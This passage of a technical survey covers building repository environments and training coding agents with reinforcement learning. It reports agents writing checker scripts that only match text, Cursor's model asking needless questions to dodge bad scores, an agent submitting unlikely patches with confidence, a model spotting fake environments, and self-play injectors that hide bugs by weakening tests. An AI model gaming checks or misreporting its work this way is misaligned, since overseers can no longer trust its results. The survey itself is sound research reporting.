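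Running the code then eliminated 93% of the remaining pull requests, and only 18% of the repositories at that stage produced any task. The researchers tried to set up each repository once, at the snapshot for its newest task, and reused that setup for all its older tasks. A project that had changed its build tools before that snapshot could therefore lose most of its older tasks. The first SWE-rebench, which was limited to Python and set up each minor version separately, turned 14% of its filtered candidates into tasks (21,336 of 153,400).

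In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to run tests before and after 102,582 merged changes to Python projects, and kept 2,308 of the changes (2.2%). For 74.5%, the tests ran but the change did not improve the results. The test run broke down for another 20.8%, and setup failed for 2.5%. None of the 294 candidates from the code formatter Black became a task. The comparison rule may account for some of this loss, because it counts only tests that appear in both runs, so a test added by the change cannot register as an improvement. Setup failures were rare partly because they chose projects with a standard test runner.

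### Real issues, descriptions written afterwards, and planted bugs

SWE-Gym, one of the early training sets, uses real issues from 11 Python projects. SWE-rebench automated the setup that SWE-Gym required people to do by hand. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, started with 33.3 million pull requests and produced 807,693 environments. The coding model in KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) was also trained mainly on real pull requests and commits, with over 100,000 environments in 12 languages.

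The person reporting a bug usually doesn't know the fix, so real issues contain the gaps and wrong guesses that an agent will meet in use. But requiring an issue leaves far fewer usable commits, as the 9% in the table above shows. *R2E-Gym* (2025) instead starts from commits and has a language model write the problem descriptions. Liang and colleagues do the same for SWE-Next, giving the model a summary of the change and evidence from the failing tests. Badertdinov and colleagues published more than 120,000 tasks with model-written descriptions alongside the 32,079 in SWE-rebench V2, and warn that they are less reliable.

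Planting a bug requires only a repository that already runs, not its commit history. According to *MEnvAgent* (2026), SWE-smith mass-produces tasks by mutating the code in a limited set of working environments. BugPilot, by Sonwane and colleagues, takes a similar approach but generates more complicated bugs. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the Qwen Team created bugs using both fixed rules and rewriting by a model, and kept a bug only if it made existing tests fail and undoing it made them pass again. In all these datasets the bugs exist before training starts, whereas in self-play the model being trained plants them.

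| Dataset | Source of the problem | Tasks | Repositories | Languages | Reported storage and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Real issues | 2,400 | 11 | Python | 6 TB |
| SWE-rebench | Real issues | 21,336 | 3,468 | Python | – |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Real issues | 32,079 | 3,617 | 20 | 26.4 TiB; $1,900 for the setup agent; 26,400 machine-hours |
| SWE-Universe | Real issues, plus 90,571 pull requests without one | 807,693 | 52,960 | Nine, plus others | – |
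| KAT-Coder-V2.5 | Real changes, descriptions rewritten | Over 100,000 environments | – | 12 | – |
| R2E-Gym (subset) | Commits, described afterwards | 4,600 | 10 | Python | 4 TB |
| SWE-Next | Merged pull requests, described afterwards | 2,308 | 311 | Python | 639 GB; 30 hours |
| SWE-smith | Planted bugs | 50,000 | 128 | Python | 295 GB |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Planted bugs | About 800,000 | – | At least nine | – |

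The sizes for SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith come from a comparison by Liang and colleagues. Both totals near 800,000 come from Alibaba, but SWE-Universe contains mined pull requests, while the 800,000 tasks for Qwen3-Coder-Next are planted bugs. The Qwen Team also used mined environments, which it reports separately.

Planted bugs take little storage because many of them share one environment. SWE-smith takes up about 6 MB per task, against roughly 2.5 GB for SWE-Gym. Planted bugs should also have fairer tests, since the tests were written for code that already exists and won't call a function whose name the solver has to guess. Liang and colleagues caution that practice on artificial changes may transfer less well to natural issues. There is less evidence on how to choose between real issues and real commits with descriptions written afterwards. In a small test, Liang and colleagues compared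 two datasets of such commits and found little difference. A model trained on 400 sessions from SWE-Next resolved 8.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on 400 sessions from R2E-Gym resolved 7.8%, a gap of two issues.

### Agents that build the environments

For the first SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues tried an agent that could install packages, look at the errors and try again. With one attempt, the agent set up eight of 18 test repositories, the same number as the fixed sequence of prompts set up with three attempts. The agent needed far more computation, however, and they kept the fixed sequence.

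The balance between the fixed sequence and the agent changed beyond Python. SWE-rebench V2 compared them on 103 tasks in ten languages with human-written setup instructions, and counted a setup as successful only if it produced exactly the same fail-to-pass tests as those instructions. The fixed sequence succeeded on 12.1% of first attempts, and at least once in ten attempts for 15.7% of tasks. An agent using the same model achieved 27.1% and 62.7%, and even an agent with a much smaller model beat the fixed sequence. Repeated attempts therefore helped the agent, which could react to errors, far more than the fixed sequence, which could not. The full run nevertheless allowed only one attempt per repository, to process as many repositories as possible.

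The agent's model calls cost about nine cents per repository, or $1,900 altogether, so more setup attempts would have added little to the bill. But every repository they rescued would have meant more containers to build and test. Building 583,809 containers took 26,400 machine-hours, or about 50 minutes for each task that survived.

Liang and colleagues build fewer environments instead. All commits to a project in the same calendar quarter share one environment, and the program copies in the right version of the code at run time. They estimate that separate images for all 102,582 candidates would have filled 30.8 TB, compared with the 639 GB they used. This comparison overstates the storage saved, because nobody needs to keep the images of rejected candidates. At their assumed 300 MB per image, the 2,308 accepted tasks would take up only about 690 GB, so sharing environments mainly saves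 time.

Other groups let agents learn from earlier successes. KwaiKAT Team's builder can look up configurations that worked for similar projects, and it starts with a preconfigured base environment and templates for each language and build system. These additions raised its success rate from 16.5% to 57.2%. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese retailer JD.com, describes a similar library of skills, with people stepping in only when the agent fails. It also notes that a container can hold a repository and still be unable to run its tests, so the developers check the two separately.

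Chen and colleagues report the highest yield, with 75.9% of their candidates with a linked issue becoming environments, compared with 7% at the corresponding stage of SWE-rebench V2. Their agent works on each pull request separately, for up to 100 turns, and has two tools that switch the code between its broken and fixed states. These let it test and correct its own work, which raised the success rate on a held-out set from 82.6% to 94%. But the standard is also easier to meet, because the agent submits a shell script that only has to signal failure on the broken code and success on the fixed code. If the developers' own tests are hard to start, the agent may write a new one.

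### Checkers that check nothing

A script can meet that standard without running the project at all. For the Django username bug, one line would do:

```
grep -qF '\Z' django/contrib/auth/validators.py
```

This command succeeds if the file contains the characters `\Z` and fails otherwise. It fails on the old code and succeeds on the new code, as required. But it would also accept a patch that corrected only one of the two validators, or one that put `\Z` in a comment, and it would reject a correct fix that didn't use `\Z`. An agent trained on such a task would learn to produce a particular string, which is a cruder version of the problem with SWE-RL's similarity score.

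Chen and colleagues found agents writing scripts like this, including one for a bug in a Scala project. They had several models build environments for 320 pull requests and used a language model to inspect each script for text matching. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Builder | Scripts that tell broken from fixed code | Flagged as text matching | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
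| Claude Sonnet 4 | 274 | 32 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 272 | 23 | 8% |
| Qwen-Next-80A3, trained for this job | 264 | 13 | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 232 | 9 | 4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 178 | 22 | 12% |

Chen and colleagues trained their own builder on successful sessions without flagged scripts. It built the most valid environments, 251 compared with 249 for Claude Opus 4.5. That lead is too small to mean much, but the trained model is much cheaper to run. During production, the detector runs inside the agent's loop, so a flagged script counts as a failed attempt and the agent has to try again.

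The detector is the weak point. Chen and colleagues used the same trained model to write the scripts and to inspect them, so it may miss flaws in its own scripts, and they give no error rate for the inspection. A script that does no text matching can also be worthless. For example, its test command might fail on the broken code because a package is missing, and never reach the intended test. KwaiKAT Team guards against this by ignoring the final success signal and reading the results of individual tests. It accepts an environment only if the run finds more than 90% of the expected tests and gives the same results when repeated.

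### Defects in the tasks that survive

The typedflow issue contains little beyond its title, and a language model gave its text a score of 3. That is the worst possible score if the model uses the same scale as the human annotations on which Badertdinov and colleagues trained it. The task remains in the dataset because they attach such scores as labels and leave the filtering to users. The clarity labels deserve little trust. They matched the human verdict in 79% of 413 test cases, but the human verdict was the same in 329 of those cases, so always giving that verdict would have matched 80%.

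SWE-rebench V2 used three language models to filter out vague issues, and kept an issue only if all three judged it clear enough. This removed 8,300 tasks, a fifth of those that had already passed the expensive stage of building and testing. In a trial of the chosen prompt on issues that people had rated, 83% of the issues a single judge flagged were too vague, but it found only 10% of the vague ones. Letting any of three judges reject an issue should catch more, though probably far from all.

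Even a clear issue can come with tests that reject correct fixes. For example, a test may call a new function by the name the developers chose, so an agent that picks a different name fails even if its code works. Badertdinov and colleagues address this by listing the names and signatures that the tests use. KwaiKAT Team rewrites the whole description, taking the problem mainly from the fix and the requirements mainly from the tests. However, a model that has seen the fix may reveal it in the description. Badertdinov and colleagues generated descriptions for 509 pull requests from SWE-bench Pro and compared them with the benchmark's own. They found that 23% of the generated descriptions revealed some implementation detail and 2.4% contained the solution itself. The repository's git history can also reveal the fix, so KwaiKAT Team deletes it.

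Filtering out flaky tests, which pass or fail at random, removed fewer tasks. Running every remaining task three times eliminated 970, or 3%. But a test that fails one time in ten gives the same result in all three runs about 73% of the time, so some noise in the rewards remains.

To avoid training on benchmark tasks, researchers must choose how much data to exclude. Chen and colleagues removed only the individual pull requests that appear in known benchmarks, which loses few tasks but lets a model practise on other bugs from the same projects. Wei and colleagues, and later Liang and colleagues, excluded every repository that SWE-bench uses. This is safer but loses some of the best-tested Python projects, including Django.

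Together, these defects greatly reduce how many tasks models solve. Badertdinov and colleagues had a model label tasks as clean or as having a problem, such as hidden names or dependence on an outside web page, then compared samples of similar size and language. With three attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28% of the clean tasks and 8% of the others, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% and 4%. Under GRPO, an impossible task mainly wastes computation.

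A test that accepts a wrong fix does more damage, because training then reinforces the mistake. The standard construction gives little protection against this, since it checks that the original code fails and the developers' fix passes, but not that the tests reject a plausible wrong fix. Chen and colleagues list wrongly accepted fixes among the known faults of their data. The agent they built to screen for such problems agrees with human judges 79% of the time.

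## Training on whole working sessions scored by tests

Once a task has a working container, a model can practise on it as a developer would, by searching the code, making an edit, running it, reading the error and trying again. SWE-RL's model answered a single prompt and got no feedback from running its code, so it could not learn to recover from a mistake. An agent that trains on whole sessions can learn this, but it may take eighty turns before the hidden tests give it a single pass or fail.

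### One training step

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run at Nebius and includes one of its tasks, from the chemistry library DeepChem. The issue reports that after a program replaces part of a dataset, the library still gives the dataset's old size. The developers fixed this by adding one line, `self.legacy_metadata = True`. The hidden test builds a dataset of ten rows, removes one, and checks that the library now counts nine.

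The agent gets the issue and a container with the repository as it was before the fix. On each turn it writes some reasoning and exactly one command, such as a text search, an edit, or a script that reproduces the bug. The session normally ends when the agent runs `submit`, and the training program then runs the hidden tests. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The DeepChem task has one fail-to-pass test and no pass-to-pass tests, so a patch that corrected the count but broke another function would still earn the full reward.

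In the first stage of the Nebius run, each iteration drew 300 tasks and sampled ten sessions on each, for a total of 3,000. After the tests scored every session, the program compared each with the other nine on the same task, as in GRPO, and updated the weights. The update counted only the tokens the model wrote, so that the model would not learn to predict text such as the output of a search command. The updated model then produced the next 3,000 sessions.

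Golubev and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a few practical changes. It sets the upper clipping limit higher than the lower one (0.3 and 0.2 in the first stage), so that unlikely choices can become more common before the clip takes effect. It drops sessions with an advantage of zero, and it averages over tokens instead of sessions, which gives long sessions more influence. Golubev and colleagues also added a penalty for sessions of ten turns or more:

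```
reward = test result − (turns − 10) / (T_max − 10)
```

T_max is the maximum number of turns, which was 40 in the first stage. A success after 25 turns earned 0.5, and a success on turn 40 earned 0, the same as a quick failure. The second stage raised T_max to 80, so a success on turn 40 earned 0.57. The agent's sessions grew much longer in that stage, probably in part because the penalty was looser. As written, the formula also ranks failures by length. If all ten attempts at a task fail, the shorter ones can still get a positive advantage, which only teaches the agent to fail sooner.

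### What long sessions make harder

Because each session gets a single score, it is harder to tell how much any one step contributed when the session is long. The agent also has no incentive to report that it couldn't solve the task, because giving up is rewarded no more than submitting a wrong patch. Golubev and colleagues observe that their agent learned to submit patches confidently even when they were unlikely to be right.

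Often, every attempt in a group gets the same result. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Trail*, had GLM-5.1, a large open-weight model, attempt 300 issues from SWE-rebench V2 five times each. Their counts imply that it solved 37 issues every time, failed on 212 every time, and had mixed results on 51. They were collecting examples for supervised training, but GRPO with groups of five would have learned from only those 51 issues, or 17%. Each extra attempt helped less: the second added about 13 solved issues on average and the fifth about three. When all five attempts failed, they had mostly edited the same files. Attempts at the same issue are therefore far from independent, so larger groups will make fewer additional issues useful for training than a calculation assuming independence would predict.

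A long session may also exceed the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) lists the open model Devstral-Small-2 at 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified with a context of 32,000 tokens, 59.1% with 64,000 and 68.0% with 256,000. Only the first two figures come from the paper's own repeated runs, but between those two, doubling the context added about nine points without further training.

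Slow sessions also delay training. The Nebius run was synchronous, so no training could start until the slowest of the 3,000 sessions had finished. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ProRL Agent*, a report on NVIDIA's training software, that the stages of a session need different resources. Setting up a container mostly means waiting for storage, running the agent depends on how fast the model generates text, and a test suite can take several minutes. The software runs sessions in a separate service with its own machines, and assigns different workers to setup, agent work and testing.

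An asynchronous design reduces waiting further by letting training continue while sessions are still running. But the model changes during a session, so a session that began with one version may train a later one. The ratio ρ in the GRPO objective, which compares a token's probability under the two versions, can correct for modest differences if the recorded probabilities are accurate. *ProRL Agent* also lets the trainer cancel sessions that have become too old to use.

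Golubev and colleagues accidentally used the wrong probabilities midway through training, when an upgrade to their text-generation software switched on a filter that discards unlikely tokens. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.5, and filtering out alternatives raises it to 0.6. The training program would still use 0.5, so its correction would be wrong. Scores improved at first, then fell after five to ten iterations, and recovered once the team removed the filter.

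### What the open runs achieved

The main published runs started very differently. Luo, Jain and colleagues trained DeepSWE in 2025 with reinforcement learning alone, for 200 steps on tasks from R2E-Gym. Golubev and colleagues began with a round of imitation because their model often wrote commands that the scaffold could not read. They ran the model ten times on each task and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 sessions that passed the tests, so they needed no stronger model to imitate. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also started with imitation, but used sessions from two other models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6.

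*CWM* (2025), from Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, describes Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model. In mid-training, the team used records of what Python programs do as they run and what happens when an agent acts in a container, on the theory that a model that can predict a command's effect will choose commands better. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on a mixture of programming, mathematics and multi-turn software tasks.

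| Run | Starting model | Training material | Hardware | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | About 4,500 tasks | 64 H100 GPUs for six days | 23% → 42.2% | 59.0% with selection; 71.0% if any of 16 passes |
| Nebius | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 7,249 tasks | 128 H200 GPUs | 11.4% → 20.5% after imitation → 39.0% | 58.4% if any of 10 passes |
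| SWE-Master | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Sessions from two other models, then similar tasks | – | 6.2% → 57.8% after imitation → 61.4% | 70.8% with selection among 8; 76.2% if any of 8 passes |
| Code World Model | Meta's own 32B model | Execution records, agent sessions, mixed tasks | – | 53.9% when finished | – |

The score for Code World Model comes from Shen and colleagues' comparison and does not show what reinforcement learning added. Other groups can measure this because Meta released checkpoints from after mid-training, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning.

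The last column contains two kinds of figure. DeepSWE's 59.0% comes from running several sessions per issue and selecting one patch. The 71.0% counts an issue as solved if any of 16 patches passes the hidden tests, so it is an upper limit on what selecting one of them could achieve. Song and colleagues select with a second model that predicts the test results without running any code. With one attempt per issue, their model scores 3.6 points higher after reinforcement learning than the supervised version does. When the selector picks from eight attempts, the lead shrinks to 0.6 points (70.8% against 70.2%). Most likely, the supervised model could already produce most of the extra fixes, and reinforcement learning raised the chance of getting them on the first try.

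The Nebius figures show a broader improvement. The original model solved 31.0% of issues in at least one of ten attempts, and the finished model solves 39.0% with a single attempt. Part of that rise comes from learning to format commands. But after the imitation stage had taught the model most of this formatting, reinforcement learning still raised the share of issues solved at least once in ten attempts from 43.0% to 58.4%. Greater consistency alone can't easily explain a gain that large, though ten attempts are too few to establish which issues the model could never have solved before.

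The second stage of the Nebius run is less convincing. It raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 35.7% to 39.0%, but the score on newer issues fell from 36.5% to 35.0% for those collected in May and barely changed for those from June. Golubev and colleagues also tested the second-stage model with twice as much context as the first-stage model, which may explain some of the gain on SWE-bench Verified.

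The groups disagree about whether to train on sessions that run out of turns, time or context. Luo, Jain and colleagues left these out of the update for DeepSWE to make training more stable, according to Song and colleagues. Golubev and colleagues warn against this because many such sessions in their run were stuck in a loop. Without them, the agent gets no penalty for looping and may do it more often. When Song and colleagues tried leaving them out, training collapsed. About 20% of their early sessions ended at a limit, and 24.3% of those already contained a working fix, but the agent had kept writing and revising tests instead of submitting. They now submit whatever patch exists at the limit and give it half the normal reward if it passes. They attribute the difference from DeepSWE to its easier tasks and lack of prior supervised training, which is plausible, but they did not test this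 directly.

Song and colleagues also changed how they calculate the advantage. They subtract the average score of the other sessions in the group from each session's score, and no longer divide by the standard deviation. If one session in 16 succeeds, its advantage is 1 instead of the 3.9 it would get in standard GRPO, so a lucky pass has less influence.

Larger open-weight models still scored higher at the time. Song and colleagues list MiniMax-M2.1 at 74.0% and GLM-4.7 at 73.8%, each in its developer's own scaffold. In the scaffold they used for SWE-Master, the same models scored 68.4% and 66.2%. Their comparison does not cover how either model was trained, so it cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

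Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has published more about its own model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining of a strong general model, followed by reinforcement learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor builds its Composer models on an open-source base. In the technical report, Cursor attributes its results mainly to more training on tasks that closely match what its users ask for, and acknowledges that Composer 2 still loses coherence in many cases.

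### Making rare successes go further

The easiest remedy is to drop tasks the agent learns nothing from. Before their second stage, Golubev and colleagues removed the tasks that their agent usually solved and those it had never solved, which left 2,028 of the 7,249. Song and colleagues applied a similar rule to their supervised data and kept only tasks on which the teachers had both succeeded and failed. This raised the resolve rate to 57.8%, from 54.2% with a random sample of successful sessions. Reinforcement learning later added the same amount, 3.6 points, to the same model's rate. But filtering also removes the tasks nobody has solved yet, and the agent could learn the most from those.

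Partial credit would reward a patch that fixes only part of a bug. In the Django username bug, each of the two validators has its own fail-to-pass test, so a patch that corrects only one could earn 0.5. The four attempts in the earlier example would then score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the partial fix would get an advantage of about +0.3 instead of −0.58. Golubev and colleagues suggest this kind of reward as future work.

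The method is harder to apply to most tasks. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so if the reward were the share of all tests passed, an agent that changed nothing would earn 51/52, or 98%. Counting only fail-to-pass tests avoids this, but with a single such test the reward is all or nothing again.

Da, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-RLVR*, use hints instead. Their agent first attempts a task alone. If it fails, a teacher model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which can see the developers' patch, writes a plan, explains the failed test or points to the right file, and the agent tries again. Each success is paired with an unaided failure on the same task. Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from stored pairs by minimising

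```
−log σ( β·[ log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ] )
```

Here w is the successful attempt and l is the failed one. π is the probability the model being trained assigns to an attempt, π_ref is the probability a fixed earlier version assigns to it, and β sets how strongly differences between the two count. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours w over l more strongly than the earlier version did. Because the pairs are stored, no containers have to run during training.

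Training with hints on 817 tasks raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 9.4% to 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Using a separately trained reward model to pick among 32 patches raised the score to 27.8%. The method reached 19.8% without hints, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts reached 20.8%. Both gaps are smaller than the standard deviations of about 3.5 points that Da and colleagues report for the trained models, so neither is reliable evidence that hints help. Some of the successful attempts also came from the teacher. The agent worked in a simplified pipeline with a locating step and a repair step, a much shorter task than a free-running session.

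Leaving hints in the training examples can do harm, because the finished agent won't have them. Da and colleagues found that supervised training worked better without the hinted attempts. In a similar test, Li and colleagues gave their agent advice drawn from earlier attempts. A model trained on the resulting sessions scored 38.4% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 41.2% for one trained on ordinary sessions. Their own method instead hides the earlier attempts from the agent. A separate program uses them to recognise a promising moment in a new session, briefly tries two of the agent's proposals there, and continues with the better one. A model trained on those sessions scored 42.8%.

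According to PulseAugur's *Cursor Composer 2.5 uses targeted feedback for AI agent training*, Cursor inserts hints where they are relevant within a single long session, so that the model learns from local feedback as well as from the final score.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) deals with sessions that outgrow the model's context. The agent can write notes to ordinary files, and just before its context is replaced, it updates a file called `CONTINUATION.md`, which it can read afterwards. The model gets no separate reward for good notes; training adjusts the probabilities of their tokens according to how the task turns out. Training uses PPO, whose value network allows each response to receive its own advantage instead of sharing one with the whole session. Sessions enter a queue as they finish, and training draws from it without waiting for the slow ones.

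After training on four kinds of task, including software repair, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.6% to 15.8%, and a 9-billion-parameter model's rose from 14.8% to 27.6%. These scores depend heavily on the test setup. The untrained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scores 15.6% in the same comparison, but *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports 69.2% for it.

It is also unclear how much the notes helped with code. On a separate set of repair tasks, the trained 4-billion-parameter model solved 26.6%, up from 10.9% before training. A competing method with special memory tools also reached 26.6%, although its agent tried those tools in only 53 of 261,941 responses during training. So most of the gain on repair may have come from practice rather than the notes. The note-taking agent did much better on research tasks.

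### How much of the gain needs reinforcement learning?

Shen and colleagues, who work mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, argue that a small team can get most of these results with supervised fine-tuning. Their method, SERA, doesn't need a real bug or a test. A teacher model receives a randomly chosen function and a vague instruction that something nearby needs fixing. It makes some change, then writes a pull-request description for it. In a second session, the teacher sees only the description and tries to reproduce the change. The comparison between the two patches is

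```
r = lines of the first patch that also appear in the second / lines in the first patch
```

If the second patch contains six of the first patch's ten lines, r is 0.6. This resembles SWE-RL's similarity score, but here it only determines which sessions are kept as examples. With up to 7,400 examples, models trained on sessions with r = 0 did as well as those trained on exact matches. Shen and colleagues suggest that a session with the wrong fix can still show how to search a repository and turn an intention into an edit. Training with GRPO is more sensitive to wrong scores than this kind of training.

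SERA and DeepSWE both start from Qwen3-32B. With a 32,000-token context, SERA reached 49.5%, while Shen and colleagues list DeepSWE at 42.2%. They put the cost of passing earlier fully open models at $2,000, or 40 GPU-days, including data generation and training. They estimate that this is 26 times cheaper than reaching the same score with SkyRL, another reinforcement learning run on Qwen3-32B. DeepSWE used 384 GPU-days, which would cost about $19,000 at SERA's implied price of $50 per GPU-day.

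The comparison leaves out the cost of creating the teacher. SERA's best model learned from GLM-4.6, which has 357 billion parameters and scores 60.8%, while DeepSWE and the Nebius run learned without a stronger model. SERA also gives its teacher a sample problem from SWE-bench Verified as a pattern for each description. Shen and colleagues say that no information about the benchmark's bugs enters the training data, but the descriptions may still resemble the benchmark's style. SERA is a cheap way to copy abilities that the teacher already has. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a student rarely exceeds its teacher by much, and that reinforcement learning may be the only way forward for the strongest models.

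SWE-Master gives the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can add to supervised training, because Song and colleagues applied it after supervised training had nearly stopped helping, with the last fifth of the examples adding little. Reinforcement learning then raised the larger model from 57.8% to 61.4%, and a 4-billion-parameter model from 27.6% to 33.4%. The larger model also ran more commands, made more edits and often kept working for 120 to 140 turns, while the supervised version tended to submit earlier. Still, supervised training had already supplied 51.6 of the 55.2 points that the larger model gained.

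Imitating first may also limit what reinforcement learning can add. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025), which trains the code-finding agent RepoNavigator, reports that supervised training improved early results but worsened final ones, and that reinforcement learning from the outset worked best. It attributes this to imitation discouraging exploration. That result concerns finding code, a shorter task than repairing it. The Nebius team had good reason to begin with imitation, because its model at first struggled to write a valid command.

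### Learning from people who use the product

Cursor can also take its reward from its users. Its Tab feature suggests edits as users type, and they accept a suggestion by pressing Tab. Cursor reported that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next round of training. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative and people typed as much as before, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted ones.

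RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* shows how simple such a reward can be. In this open experiment, a modified editor reports success if the user presses Tab to accept a suggestion, and failure if the user edits something else or lets ten seconds pass. A correct suggestion is therefore recorded as a failure if the developer takes more than ten seconds to check it.

A full agent session has no single answer key to score it against. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes how the company trains its agent model on live use. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the weights. It can release a new version every five hours. One reason to train on live use is that simulated tasks differ from real ones. Federico Cassano, discussing Composer's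 training on Sequoia Capital's podcast, said the model can sometimes detect when it is running in a fake environment.

The reported gains are small. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and the summary gives no margin of error.

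The measures are also indirect. An edit may stay in the code only because nobody looked at it closely, and a user may complain because the request was unclear. The model learned to avoid some bad scores by asking unnecessary questions instead of making edits, a form of reward hacking. Live rewards cover requests that have no tests, but collecting them requires a product with enough users to produce billions of tokens between versions.

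## Self-play in which one model plants bugs and repairs them

Self-play SWE-RL has a model break the code in a working repository and then has the same model repair it. The method needs neither users' reactions nor bug reports. It starts from a container that holds the source code and its installed dependencies, but no issues and no command for running the tests. The team released the method in December 2025, and the paper, *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2026), later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. Its first author, Wei, was also first author on SWE-RL.

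### An answer key for free

AlphaZero, a game-playing program, is the best-known success of self-play. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it began with random moves and no knowledge beyond the rules, and within 24 hours it played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. It learned from games against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did, and the rules determined the winner.

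Programming has no opponent and no rules that decide a winner, so *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives one language model two roles. In one type of task, the model as proposer writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model as solver then has to predict that output. In two other types, the solver has to supply a missing input or a missing program. Because the interpreter checks the answers, the proposer can set problems that it couldn't reliably solve itself. Zhao and colleagues liken their method to AlphaZero because no person sets the problems, although their model was first pretrained on human text and code.

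Self-play SWE-RL applies the same division of roles to whole repositories. The injector plants a bug in working code, and the solver tries to repair it. Every planted bug has at least one known solution, the original code, so nobody has to write a reference patch.

### The five files of a bug

The injector works as an agent, with a shell and an editor. It explores the repository, finds tests that cover a good part of the code, and works out how to run them. It then plants the bug and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch it. Finally it submits five files, which together form the bug artifact. The last column of this table shows what they might contain if the injector brought back the Django username bug:

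| File | Purpose | For the username bug |
|---|---|---|
| `test_files.txt` | Lists the chosen test files | The file with the validator tests |
| `test_script.sh` | Runs the tests | Django's test command for that file |
| `parse_test_output.py` | Turns the test log into a pass or fail for each test | A short Python script |
| `bug_patch.diff` | Plants the bug, in code files only | `\Z` becomes `$` again, twice |
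| `test_patch.diff` | Weakens the tests, in test files only | Deletes the names ending in a line break |

The instructions limit the test run to 90 seconds, forbid comments that give the bug away, and require the injector to delete tests instead of commenting them out. The team acknowledges that somebody could misuse a model's skill at hiding bugs.

A program then checks the artifact. There must be enough chosen tests, and they must pass on the original code. The bug must change a minimum number of code files and make a minimum number of tests fail. Weakening the tests must hide some of those failures.

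Another check reverts each changed file on its own, leaving the rest of the bug in place. At least one failing test must then pass. Suppose the injector had also edited a comment in Django's login form to reach the minimum number of files. Reverting the login form would change no test results, so the program would reject the artifact. The check can also reject a real bug. If changes in two files each break the same single test, reverting either file leaves that test failing.

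### Removed tests as the description of the task

The solver starts with the broken code and the weakened tests. Instead of an issue, it gets a fixed message saying that somebody is improving the test suite and that the current code fails the new tests. The message includes the test patch in reverse, which shows the tests the injector removed. For the username bug, the solver would see two lists of forbidden names with the line-break entries restored.

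The team had also tried having the model write issue descriptions. These often copied the test patch or made no sense, and eventually they all followed the same pattern. The team blames the limited language skills of its 32-billion-parameter model and a reward that did little to encourage clear or varied writing.

Tests are more precise than most bug reports, but the solver can see the tests it will be scored on. A patch that rejected only the names in Django's test file would pass, but the validators would still accept every other name that ended in a line break. The team says it did not observe such overfitting, and suggests keeping some tests private in future versions. Editing the tests wouldn't help the solver, because the scoring program restores the original files before running them.

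A failed repair can become a new task. If the solver corrects the Unicode validator but leaves the ASCII one broken, the code is in a state the injector never produced. The system gives this state back to the solver as a second-order bug, with the same tests to pass. A second-order bug may be easier than the original, as it is here, or harder if the failed repair damaged something else. The team does not create third-order bugs, since these would be more likely to overlap with existing ones.

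### Two rewards that pull in opposite directions

The solver's reward depends only on the tests:

```
+1   if all tests pass
−1   otherwise
```

The injector's reward depends on the solve rate s, the share of the solver's attempts at that bug that succeed:

```
−1            if the bug fails a check
−0.8          if s = 0 or s = 1
1 − 1.8·s     otherwise
```

The solver usually makes eight attempts at each bug, which gives these values:

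| Successful repairs out of 8 | Solve rate | Injector's reward | Solver's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.775 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.55 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.75 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | −0.575 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1 | −0.8 | 1 |

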